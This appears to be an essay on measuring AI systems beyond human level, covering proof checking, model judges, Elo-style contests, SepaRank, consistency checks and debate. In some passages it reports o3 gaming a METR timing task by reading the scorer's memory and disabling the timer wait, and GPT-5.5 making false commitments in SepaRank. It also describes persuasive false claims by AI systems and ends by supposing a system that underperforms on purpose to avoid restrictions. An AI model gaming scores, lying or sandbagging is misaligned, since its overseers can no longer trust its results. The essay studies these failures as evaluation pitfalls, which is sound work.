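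OpenAI also says its model has solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists checked whether about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Checking that the formal statement matched the problem was probably harder here than for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib.

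### When models or experts do the marking

Formal proof isn't practical for every problem, because Mathlib may lack the definitions or earlier results that the proof needs. For some of the Erdős problems, a model might find a correct argument but use up its budget rebuilding the background in Lean. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) accepts ordinary written arguments instead. It uses 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and four language models mark every answer. The table shows how many problems each judge considered solved.

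| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge: Kimi K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Astra comes first whichever model does the marking, but the ranking of the others depends on the judge. Of the four judges, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the highest marks to both OpenAI models and the lowest to all five others. It may favour arguments written in a style like its own, or it may be the best judge, able to follow correct proofs that the other judges reject and to spot errors that they miss. We can't tell which from the marks, because there is no answer key to compare them with.

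All four judges accepted eight of Astra's answers as solutions. Their agreement is some evidence that those answers are right, but Li and colleagues warn that the judges may share errors, and no independent experts have yet reviewed the answers. The choice of problems also affects the results. With Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, Astra solved eight of the 36 physics problems but only one of the 46 mathematics problems, mostly because the mathematics problems included broad, long-standing conjectures such as Goldbach's.

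UQ, a benchmark from 2025, consists of 500 questions that nobody had answered on question-and-answer websites. Models screen the proposed answers, and people then check those that pass. When UQ was released, the best model's answers passed the screening for 15% of the questions, and people had confirmed only some of these as correct.

Experts do all the marking in the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not published the solutions, so every problem is known to be solvable. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 answers to ten problems without knowing who had written them. Seven problems received at least one passing answer. Referees can also assess whether a proof is original and well explained, which Lean can't, but the organisers have to repeat all this work for every new system.

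### Speed and other measured quantities

Some tasks have a numerical score instead of a right answer. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models repeatedly rewrite a program while another program scores each version and keeps the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also found an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which 593 spheres touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check the arrangement by calculating the distances between the spheres.

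Records like these can pass the best human result without anyone having to extend the scale, but some scales have an upper limit. Mathematicians have proved that at most 868 spheres can touch the central one in 11 dimensions. The best possible arrangement may have far fewer, in which case systems' results could stop improving because no better arrangement exists.

In one Anthropic task, a model has to speed up the code for training a small language model. Anthropic's models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The newer model's speed-up is 13 times the person's, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better the model is at the task. A speed-up of 4 times is two doublings and one of 52 times is about 5.7, and the later doublings may be much harder than the early ones. It's also unclear how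 far a skilled person would get with a few weeks.

The size of a speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Suppose a program takes 100 minutes, and the calculations it can't avoid take one minute on the same computer. The largest possible speed-up is 100 times. A system that makes the program 52 times faster cuts the running time to about 1.9 minutes, so even a perfect system could save less than one more minute. If the original code had been twice as slow, the same final program would have counted as a 104-times speed-up.

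A model can also raise its score without doing the task. In 2025 METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model's program searched the scoring software's memory for the answer the software had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the calculation to finish. Testers can block each trick they discover, but a more capable system may find others they haven't thought of. They therefore need to check the result as reliably as they time it, for example by training the small language model again on a separate computer and measuring its loss.

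### Forecasts scored by events

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the test is set, so it can't be in the training data. Events provide the answer later. The usual score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

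Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Answering 100% gives an expected score of 0.30, and answering 50% gives 0.25.

The example also shows why forecasting scores have a limit, though not one set by human ability. Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every such event would average 0.21, because the outcomes are partly random. We usually don't know the limit for real questions, so when the best systems stop improving, they may have reached it or may lack the skill to reach it.

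The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison doesn't include any model released in 2026, so it can't show whether models have caught up.

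A gap of 0.02 takes many questions to detect. If the difference between two forecasters' scores typically varies by 0.15 from one question to the next, the margin of error after 100 questions is about 0.03. The margin is larger if the questions are related, as when one election decides twenty of them. Questions about the next decade take a decade to score, although testers can check sooner whether a system's forecasts are logically consistent.

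### What these tests leave out

Much important work is hard to check. A head teacher who reorganises a school may not know for years whether it helped, and even then can't see what would have happened otherwise. Research also involves choosing what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Their benchmark doesn't test this discovery, because it supplies the statements. Epoch AI adds that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive mathematical results from AI had applied known techniques rather than new theory. Mathematicians can't say whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an exception until they have understood it.

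A more serious problem for measuring general ability is that checks that are easy to run are also useful for training. Developers can use marks from Lean, a timer or a set of past forecasting questions for reinforcement learning. They can therefore improve models most easily on the kinds of task in these tests, and scores may rise faster than ability at work that nobody can mark automatically. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results outside mathematics suggest that this can happen.

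Defenders of these tests can reply that solving open problems requires planning, persistence and noticing mistakes, which are useful almost everywhere. That is plausible, and it can be tested with tasks whose results can be checked reliably, but too slowly or expensively for training. For example, a system could propose drugs for a disease, and clinical trials could show which work. Developers couldn't run a million trials to train the system, so success would be better evidence that its ability carries over from mathematics and programming.

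## Contests between systems

Contests measure systems against one another, whereas a proof checker or a timer measures a system against a problem. Chess players have been rated through contests for decades, and nobody has to decide in advance what a perfect player would do. In principle, the same approach can rate AI systems that are all better than any person.

### How relative ratings work

The World Chess Federation adopted the physicist Arpad Elo's rating system in 1970. The system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings:

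E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

R_a and R_b are the players' ratings, and E is player A's expected score, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A is rated 700 points higher, the power of ten is 10^(−1.75), or about 0.018, so E is 1/1.018, or about 0.98 points per game.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a fixed number and E is the predicted result. If K is 20, a favourite with a 700-point lead gains 0.35 points for a win and loses 19.65 for a loss. Ratings settle when results match the predictions. Apart from the units, the formula for E is the same as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of the question.

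Magnus Carlsen reached the highest chess rating any person has had, 2,882, in 2014. Rating lists for chess programs put Stockfish at a little over 3,600, about 700 points higher. The comparison is rough because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. The programs' ratings kept rising long after people stopped being useful opponents, because programs can be rated against each other. A program earns a rating of 3,600 by beating programs rated 3,500, which earned theirs against slightly weaker ones.

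Chess makes it easy to compare systems that play better than any human, because the rules decide who has won. A spectator who doesn't understand the players' moves can still check that a position is checkmate. The players also make the game difficult for each other. But chess ratings probably have a limit. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so two nearly perfect programs would draw almost every game. Testers already start many games between programs from unbalanced positions to get decisive results.

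### When people choose the winner

No rule determines which of two essays or two pieces of medical advice is better, as checkmate determines the winner in chess. LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, lets people decide. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into ratings on a scale like Elo's.

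Voters reward style as well as correctness. In 2024 the site's operators estimated how much length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points, influenced the votes. When they corrected for this, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second, while the version it released to the public ranked 32nd.

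Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticised how LMArena treated companies. Some had tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after release would gradually remove that error. Singh's team also found that the largest companies received far more of the site's data on what voters ask and prefer, and could train on it, an advantage that new votes would not remove.

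Even if LMArena fixed these faults, its voters' ability to judge answers would still limit what it can measure. Suppose one model gives the better answer to every question in a set of hard physics problems. It would win every vote if voters could always tell, but if they recognise the better answer only 10% of the time and otherwise choose at random, it wins 55% of the votes, a rating lead of just 35 points.

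This ceiling is hard to notice because the ratings have no maximum. Once voters can't tell which answer is more correct, a developer can still raise a model's rating by making its answers more pleasant or more confident, and the leaderboard will look the same as if the model had become more capable.

### Letting the models set the questions

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that all absolute scales must fail above human level. Examiners weaker than the systems they test may not know which tasks would separate those systems or how to check the answers, and hiring more such examiners won't help.

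The argument is too strong for tasks that a machine can check. For example, Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 open conjectures separated GPT-6 Astra from four other models. The argument is more convincing for open-ended questions, because neither Lean nor a timer can score the answers.

As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose letting the systems examine one another, an idea with a long history in mathematics. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, while Fior solved none. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) revived the format with 19 entrants, some of which were the same model at two levels of reasoning effort. Each entrant wrote 30 problems and attempted all the others'.

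GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with a rating of 2268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214. This gap means that GPT-5.4 has a 58% chance of solving a problem that Gemini has a 50% chance of solving. But Gemini wrote the hardest problems and narrowly took first place when Xu and colleagues weighted solving and writing equally. The contest also became harder as stronger models joined. At least one of the three best older solvers failed to solve 28% of the problems written by the two newest models, compared with 8% of those written by the other models. This is some evidence against Esposito and Zhang's assumption that harder questions require increasingly rare human experts.

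MathDuels still needs a judge, because a model may set a faulty problem or give the wrong answer to its own problem. GPT-5.4, itself a contestant, judged the 570 problems and rejected 11. Gemini 3.1 Pro rechecked 414 of them and agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep 97.5% of those, so favouritism probably had little effect. This agreement is less reassuring for problems that are too hard for both judges. If a new model set a problem that only it could solve, the judge might not recognise the right answer, and the best judge's ability would again limit what the contest could measure.

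In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six models ask each other what a piece of code would output. This required no judge, because running the code gives the answer. They found that weaker models could consistently rank stronger ones. This is encouraging for measuring systems more capable than their examiners, but only on questions that a computer can settle.

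Model-written questions can also be hard without testing intelligence. Han's team gives the example "What number am I thinking of?" in their blog post *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*. An opponent of any intelligence will usually get this wrong. Publishing the question in full doesn't solve the problem, because a setter can multiply two very large primes and ask for the factors, which only it knows. A mediocre model could beat a brilliant one in a duel this way. MathDuels' scoring is also open to this exploit, since a problem that no other model can solve counts as very difficult and raises its author's rating.

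### A panel instead of an opponent

Han's team calls its approach adversarial psychometrics and its contest SepaRank. The setter tries to split a panel of models instead of defeating a single opponent. Each challenge works as follows:

1. The setter writes a yes-or-no challenge that the whole panel can read, and commits to an answer, 1 or 0, which the panel can't yet see.
2. Each panel member states the probability that the committed answer is 1.
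3. The setter earns four times the variance of those probabilities.
4. Each panel member is penalised by the Brier rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

If the five panel members answer 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6. Three answers are 0.4 away from it and two are 0.6 away, so the variance is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/5, or 0.24, and the setter earns 0.96. If all five answer 0.5, the variance is zero and the setter earns nothing. The same happens if all five answer 1, because a challenge that everyone finds easy doesn't separate the members.

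A question about a secret number should therefore earn nothing, because no panel member has any information about the answer and all of them should give a probability of 0.5. The same goes for a question about the factors of an enormous number, as long as every member is equally unable to find them.

This defence relies on panel members recognising when they don't know the answer. If four members answer 0.5 to a question about a secret and one overconfident member answers 1, the setter earns 0.16. It would earn the same for a fair question that only the fifth member could work out. Over many rounds, the penalties will show that the member is overconfident, but the setter keeps its reward. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini was confidently wrong 40% of the time. Its average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5.

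### The SepaRank experiment

Han's team entered 11 models from five companies in ten games of 20 rounds. To save money, the team allowed the models little or no reasoning. In every round, each model set one challenge for a panel of five others. The challenge was a short Python program that returned 0 or 1 in one version of the contest, and a question in ordinary language in the other. A model's score in each round combined its results as setter and as panel member, both measured relative to the average of the field.

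*Measuring intelligence beyond human*, a newsletter's summary of the paper, gives totals for the program version:

| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +12.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +9.7 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.7-Max | +3.3 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4o mini (last) | −6.9 ± 2.2 |

With questions in ordinary language, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 again took the top two places, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The rankings of the 11 models were very similar for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.93.

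In the program version, Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest penalties as a panel member but came fifth overall, because as a setter it gave panels too much help. It put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs, and panels usually agreed on the answer. Most people would want such comments in code that a model wrote for them.

GPT-5.5 tended to do the opposite. One of its programs used a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which Python treats as unequal to itself. Python still considers a list containing NaN equal to itself, because it first checks whether the items are the same object, so the program returned 1. GPT-5.5 committed to 1 in one game and to 0 in another.

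Panel members had to predict the committed answer even if it was false. A false commitment could therefore split the panel between members who worked out what the program did and members who expected a trick. Across all models, 13% of commitments in the program version were false, and these earned setters 2.4 times as much as honest ones. GPT-5.5 committed to a false answer 41% of the time.

This exploit should weaken as panels become more suspicious. If a setter lies unpredictably, the best response is 0.5, and the setter gains nothing if the panel gives it. In a further run in which models could reason and see who had set each question, Qwen 3.7-Max detected that one player had denied that 2 + 2 equals 4, and answered 0.5. But a contest in which players mostly lie and distrust each other would measure little else. The organisers could score answers about programs against what the code returns,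 but they have no such check for ordinary questions, where the method was supposed to replace a judge.

Some setters also split panels by asking whether the reader's own player name was on a list, so that the true answer differed between panel members. Models also copied questions that had worked. According to *Measuring intelligence beyond human*, duplicates rose from 3% of ordinary-language questions in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. To prevent repetition in their own contest, Gould and colleagues had rejected questions too similar to a player's earlier ones, but a rule against copying other players would also have to compare questions across players.

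Han's team argues that SepaRank measures general ability, citing a correlation of 0.94 between its scores and the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. With 11 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.8, and a group that includes both GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5 is easy to rank. The correlation also can't show that SepaRank works where benchmarks fail, because the comparison depends on benchmarks that work. Many of the challenges were within human ability, such as the question of whether France shares a border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana).

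### What a rating can't tell us

A rating measures how well a player does against other players, not what the player can do in absolute terms. A 200-point lead means an expected score of 76% whether the players are beginners or world champions. SepaRank's scores are also relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved but their results against one another did not change. Finding out whether a system can design a working drug requires testing it on that task directly.

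Ratings also depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so all three have the same rating. B's developer then enters nine near-copies of B, which draw with one another. A now wins ten of its eleven matches and C wins only one, so A moves to the top and C to the bottom, though neither has changed. Real pools contain many related models. OpenAI and Google made nine of the 19 entrants in MathDuels. Gould and colleagues found that models can write questions that suit their own abilities, and these questions may also suit related models.

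Skill at the contest may count for more than the ability the contest is meant to reveal, as with GPT-5.5's false commitments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, says the main danger in competitive evaluation is that a participant will exploit this gap between the score and what it is supposed to represent. The danger grows if developers train models to win. A general measure also shouldn't give half its weight to one skill such as setting questions that split a panel, though Han's team could reasonably reply that this skill requires understanding what other minds know, which is itself part of intelligence.

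A system that no other system can match has no definite rating. If it wins 1,000 games out of 1,000, its expected score is probably at least 99.7%, which puts it at least 1,000 points ahead, but a lead of 5,000 would fit the results just as well. In SepaRank, a system that correctly predicted every committed answer would have a penalty of zero, and so would a far more capable one. The more capable system couldn't gain by setting harder challenges either, because a panel with no basis for predicting the answers would answer 0.5 and incur no penalty.

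Testers could give such a system a handicap, such as a hundredth of its usual test-time compute, and see whether it still wins. They could also match it against its earlier versions. If each of ten successive versions scores 76% against the one before, the last is rated about 2,000 points above the original. But a new version can improve by learning its predecessors' particular weaknesses, so its rating may rise much more than its performance against unrelated systems improves.

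## Answers that nobody can mark

A contest still needs a way to decide who won, and some questions don't have one. Suppose an AI system advises a court to refuse a suspect bail. If the court follows the advice, nobody can find out whether the suspect would have committed a crime while on bail. There is no proof to check, and comparing the advice with a rival system's different advice doesn't show which is better.

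Testers can still learn something from such answers, but each method of doing so replaces the missing answer key with an assumption.

### Checking answers against one another

An examiner who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes tell that two answers contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the examiner can't tell which. The method assumes that the true answers are related in the way the examiner expects, which may not hold if two wordings of a question look equivalent but describe slightly different events.

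Suppose a system gives event A a probability of 0.7 and "not A" a probability of 0.5. The second forecast implies that A has a probability of 0.5, which is 0.2 lower than the first, so at least one of the forecasts must be off by 0.1 or more, whatever the true chance of A is. The system would also lose money if it bet according to its forecasts. It would pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if A happens and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if A doesn't happen, spending £1.20 and always getting back £1.

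Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect either side's chances, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated that Black had a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force mate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to zero.

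Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only three- to sevenfold. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less consistent when they forecast events. The table shows how often they seriously violated four rules.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
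| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise (or only fall) over time do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row partly reflects a stricter standard. For the first two rules, a discrepancy had to exceed 0.2 to count as serious, but for Bayes' rule the team took the square root of the discrepancy first, so anything above 0.04 counted.

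In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. The team then altered the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that the model made a mistake in these cases without knowing the right decision in any of them.

Passing such checks proves very little, however. A system that always answers 50% never breaks the first rule, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass the rotation test but lose every game to Leela. Adding more rules catches the crudest cases. For example, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both, and a system that always answers 50% breaks this rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a forecaster who treats every football match as an independent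 coin toss, and calculates correctly from there, will pass every check of this kind without knowing anything about football.

Consistency might still be a useful clue to accuracy among systems that make real forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared ten kinds of inconsistency with Brier scores on questions that had since been answered. Violations of the rule about A and B had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Errors on MMLU had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38. But for the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so how well consistency tracks accuracy depends heavily on the rule.

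Part of the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy arises because better models tend to do better on both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, their accuracy did not reliably improve. If developers trained models to pass the consistency checks, the correlation could disappear.

### Beating the annotators without a true answer key

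For some tasks, people can answer every question, but no one is reliably right. In sentiment classification, for example, annotators decide whether a film review is positive or negative. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how a tester could prove that a program is more accurate than the average annotator without knowing the right answers.

The proof puts an upper limit on the annotators' accuracy and a lower limit on the program's:

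annotators' average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators)

program's accuracy ≥ program's agreement with the annotators' majority answer

The first limit holds because two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least 81%. If equally accurate annotators agree on only 81%, then none of them can be more than 90% accurate. To cover annotators of unequal accuracy, the strict version of the limit also includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which raises the limit. If the program agrees with the majority on 92% of the questions, and the second limit holds too, the program is more accurate than the average annotator.

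The first limit only requires that when one annotator is right, the others are no less likely to be right than usual. The annotators don't have to be independent. If they share mistakes, they agree more often, which raises the limit and makes it harder for the program to win.

The second limit depends on the riskier assumption that, when the majority is wrong, the program is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. This may not hold for a program trained on people's answers, because it may have learned their mistakes.

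Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which ten are misleading. Annotators are right 90% of the time on the ordinary questions and 20% on the misleading ones, so their average accuracy is 83%. They agree on about 81% of the questions, which puts the upper limit on their accuracy at about 90%. With enough annotators, the majority is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misleading ones. A program gets 81 of the 90 ordinary questions right and all ten misleading ones wrong. It agrees with the majority on 91 questions, which is above the 90% limit, so by this method it counts as better than the average annotator. Its true accuracy is 81%, which is below the annotators' average of 83%.

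Xu, Walder and Xu checked their two assumptions on two tasks with known answers, including finding the most common colour in a picture, and both assumptions held. But the programs learned from computer-generated pictures, not from people's answers, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes that programs inherit from people.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the program SemBERT agreed with the majority of annotators on 91.9% of pairs, above the strict upper limit of 90.4% for the annotators themselves. On five-way sentiment classification, no program exceeded the annotators' limit. SemBERT's result doesn't show that it understands sentences better than people do. McCoy and colleagues had already shown that BERT, the model SemBERT builds on, fails badly on sentence pairs chosen so that its shortcuts give the wrong answer.

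The method also can't show how far a program exceeds the annotators, because the majority's mistakes limit the program's score just as errors in an answer key do.

### Reading how a system solved a problem

When two systems get every question right, their work may still show which is more capable. A teacher who reads two correct solutions to an easy problem may notice that one pupil saw the method immediately and the other found it by chance. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether language models can be compared this way.

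The researchers used past models to simulate saturation. For each half-year, they took the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and collected newer models' correct solutions to them, including the reasoning and any use of tools. A language model then compared pairs of solutions and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used these judgments and the known abilities of the older models to estimate the newer models' abilities on the harder questions, as measured with item response theory.

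Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the scores. Marking each solution on its own gave an error of 1.01, and measuring simple features such as length gave 0.86.

The fivefold improvement was over a weak baseline. Every model had a perfect score on the easy questions, so the baseline gave each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. Assuming the usual half-year of progress would have given better estimates. The improvement was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity, not in science or mathematics. Still, the method's errors did not grow when a new model was further ahead of the older ones, which is encouraging for measurement beyond the range of existing tests.

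The method failed in mathematics when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. It underestimated the ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and its average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models. On the logistic curve with *a* equal to 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units means predicting a success rate of 8% on questions that the model gets right half the time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the squared error.

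The method assumes that the signs of ability in older models' work mean the same thing in a new model's. This is reasonable for an improved version of a familiar design, but least reliable for a new kind of system, where testers would most need the estimate. Such a system might solve easy problems in a way that looks clumsy or pointless to the judge, yet be far better at hard ones. Developers can also withhold a model's reasoning, and in science the squared error rose from 0.27 to 0.94 without it.

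### Judges who hear both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. The judge might not be able to find the flaw in a false argument, but could recognise it when the other system pointed it out. The method therefore assumes that a capable critic can explain the flaw in terms the judge can follow, and some false arguments may be too complicated for that.

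To test whether debate helps, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. In early experiments, debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped in this set-up, but helped less when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from hearing quotations from the passage, which wouldn't help a judge who had all the evidence but couldn't understand it.

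In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who had no special access to the answers and no expertise in the subjects. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy. Participants chose between two claims before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the team had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The improvement is substantial, but random guessing would score 50%, so judgments this accurate are still a poor substitute for an answer key.

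When a single AI adviser argued for one of the two claims, people's accuracy barely changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The adviser argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, so good and bad advice may have cancelled out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single adviser raised AI judges' accuracy when it argued for the truth and sharply lowered it when it didn't, while debate gave steadier results.

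Debate was less helpful to the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy. In panels made up of copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

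Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a second copy criticise the solution and a weaker model judge whether it was right. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added nothing to the first criticism. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. The explanation makes sense, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

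Success with programs and puzzles is weak evidence that debate would help on questions that nobody can mark. If a critic names an input that makes a program crash, the judge can work through what happens, but a critic of advice about bail may have no objection that the judge can check as directly.

### When a judge's approval stops being evidence

A system can also win approval by being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in online conversations about British policy. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated conversation, those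 who talked to an AI system gave about 21p more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more.

People could barely tell when the persuader was making false claims. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

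These were opinions about policy, not judgments about whether an answer was right, and nobody argued the other side, as an opponent would in a debate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges with a single adviser were less accurate when the adviser was a stronger model, because they agreed with it more often.

Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and judges approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of all answers, and 75% of the approved answers are right. A more persuasive system is equally accurate, but judges approve 80% of its wrong answers and still 90% of its right ones. Its approval rate is 85%, so it looks much better, but only 53% of its approved answers are right.

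Testers could look for this by including questions with known answers and counting how often judges approve wrong answers. They would have to assume that the system is no more persuasive on the questions they can't check. They could also limit how much the system writes, to keep it from overwhelming judges. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But such a limit may also prevent a system from explaining a correct answer that is complicated.

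### A system has to try

All these methods, and every test with an answer key, also assume that the system's training and instructions lead it to use the ability it has. A valid proof shows that the system can find one, but a failed attempt may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it didn't use it.

Suppose a system can solve 90 problems out of 100, but it learned in training to avoid scores that would lead its developers to restrict it. If it expects restrictions above 60, it may solve exactly 60 and score the same as a weaker system. It could also lose games on purpose or make its correct solutions look clumsy. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low ability unless testers have other reasons to think the system was trying.

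Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect dishonest answers, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. This may work against a system that invents each wrong answer separately, but is less likely to work against one that can predict what a weaker system would say and gives that answer every time.
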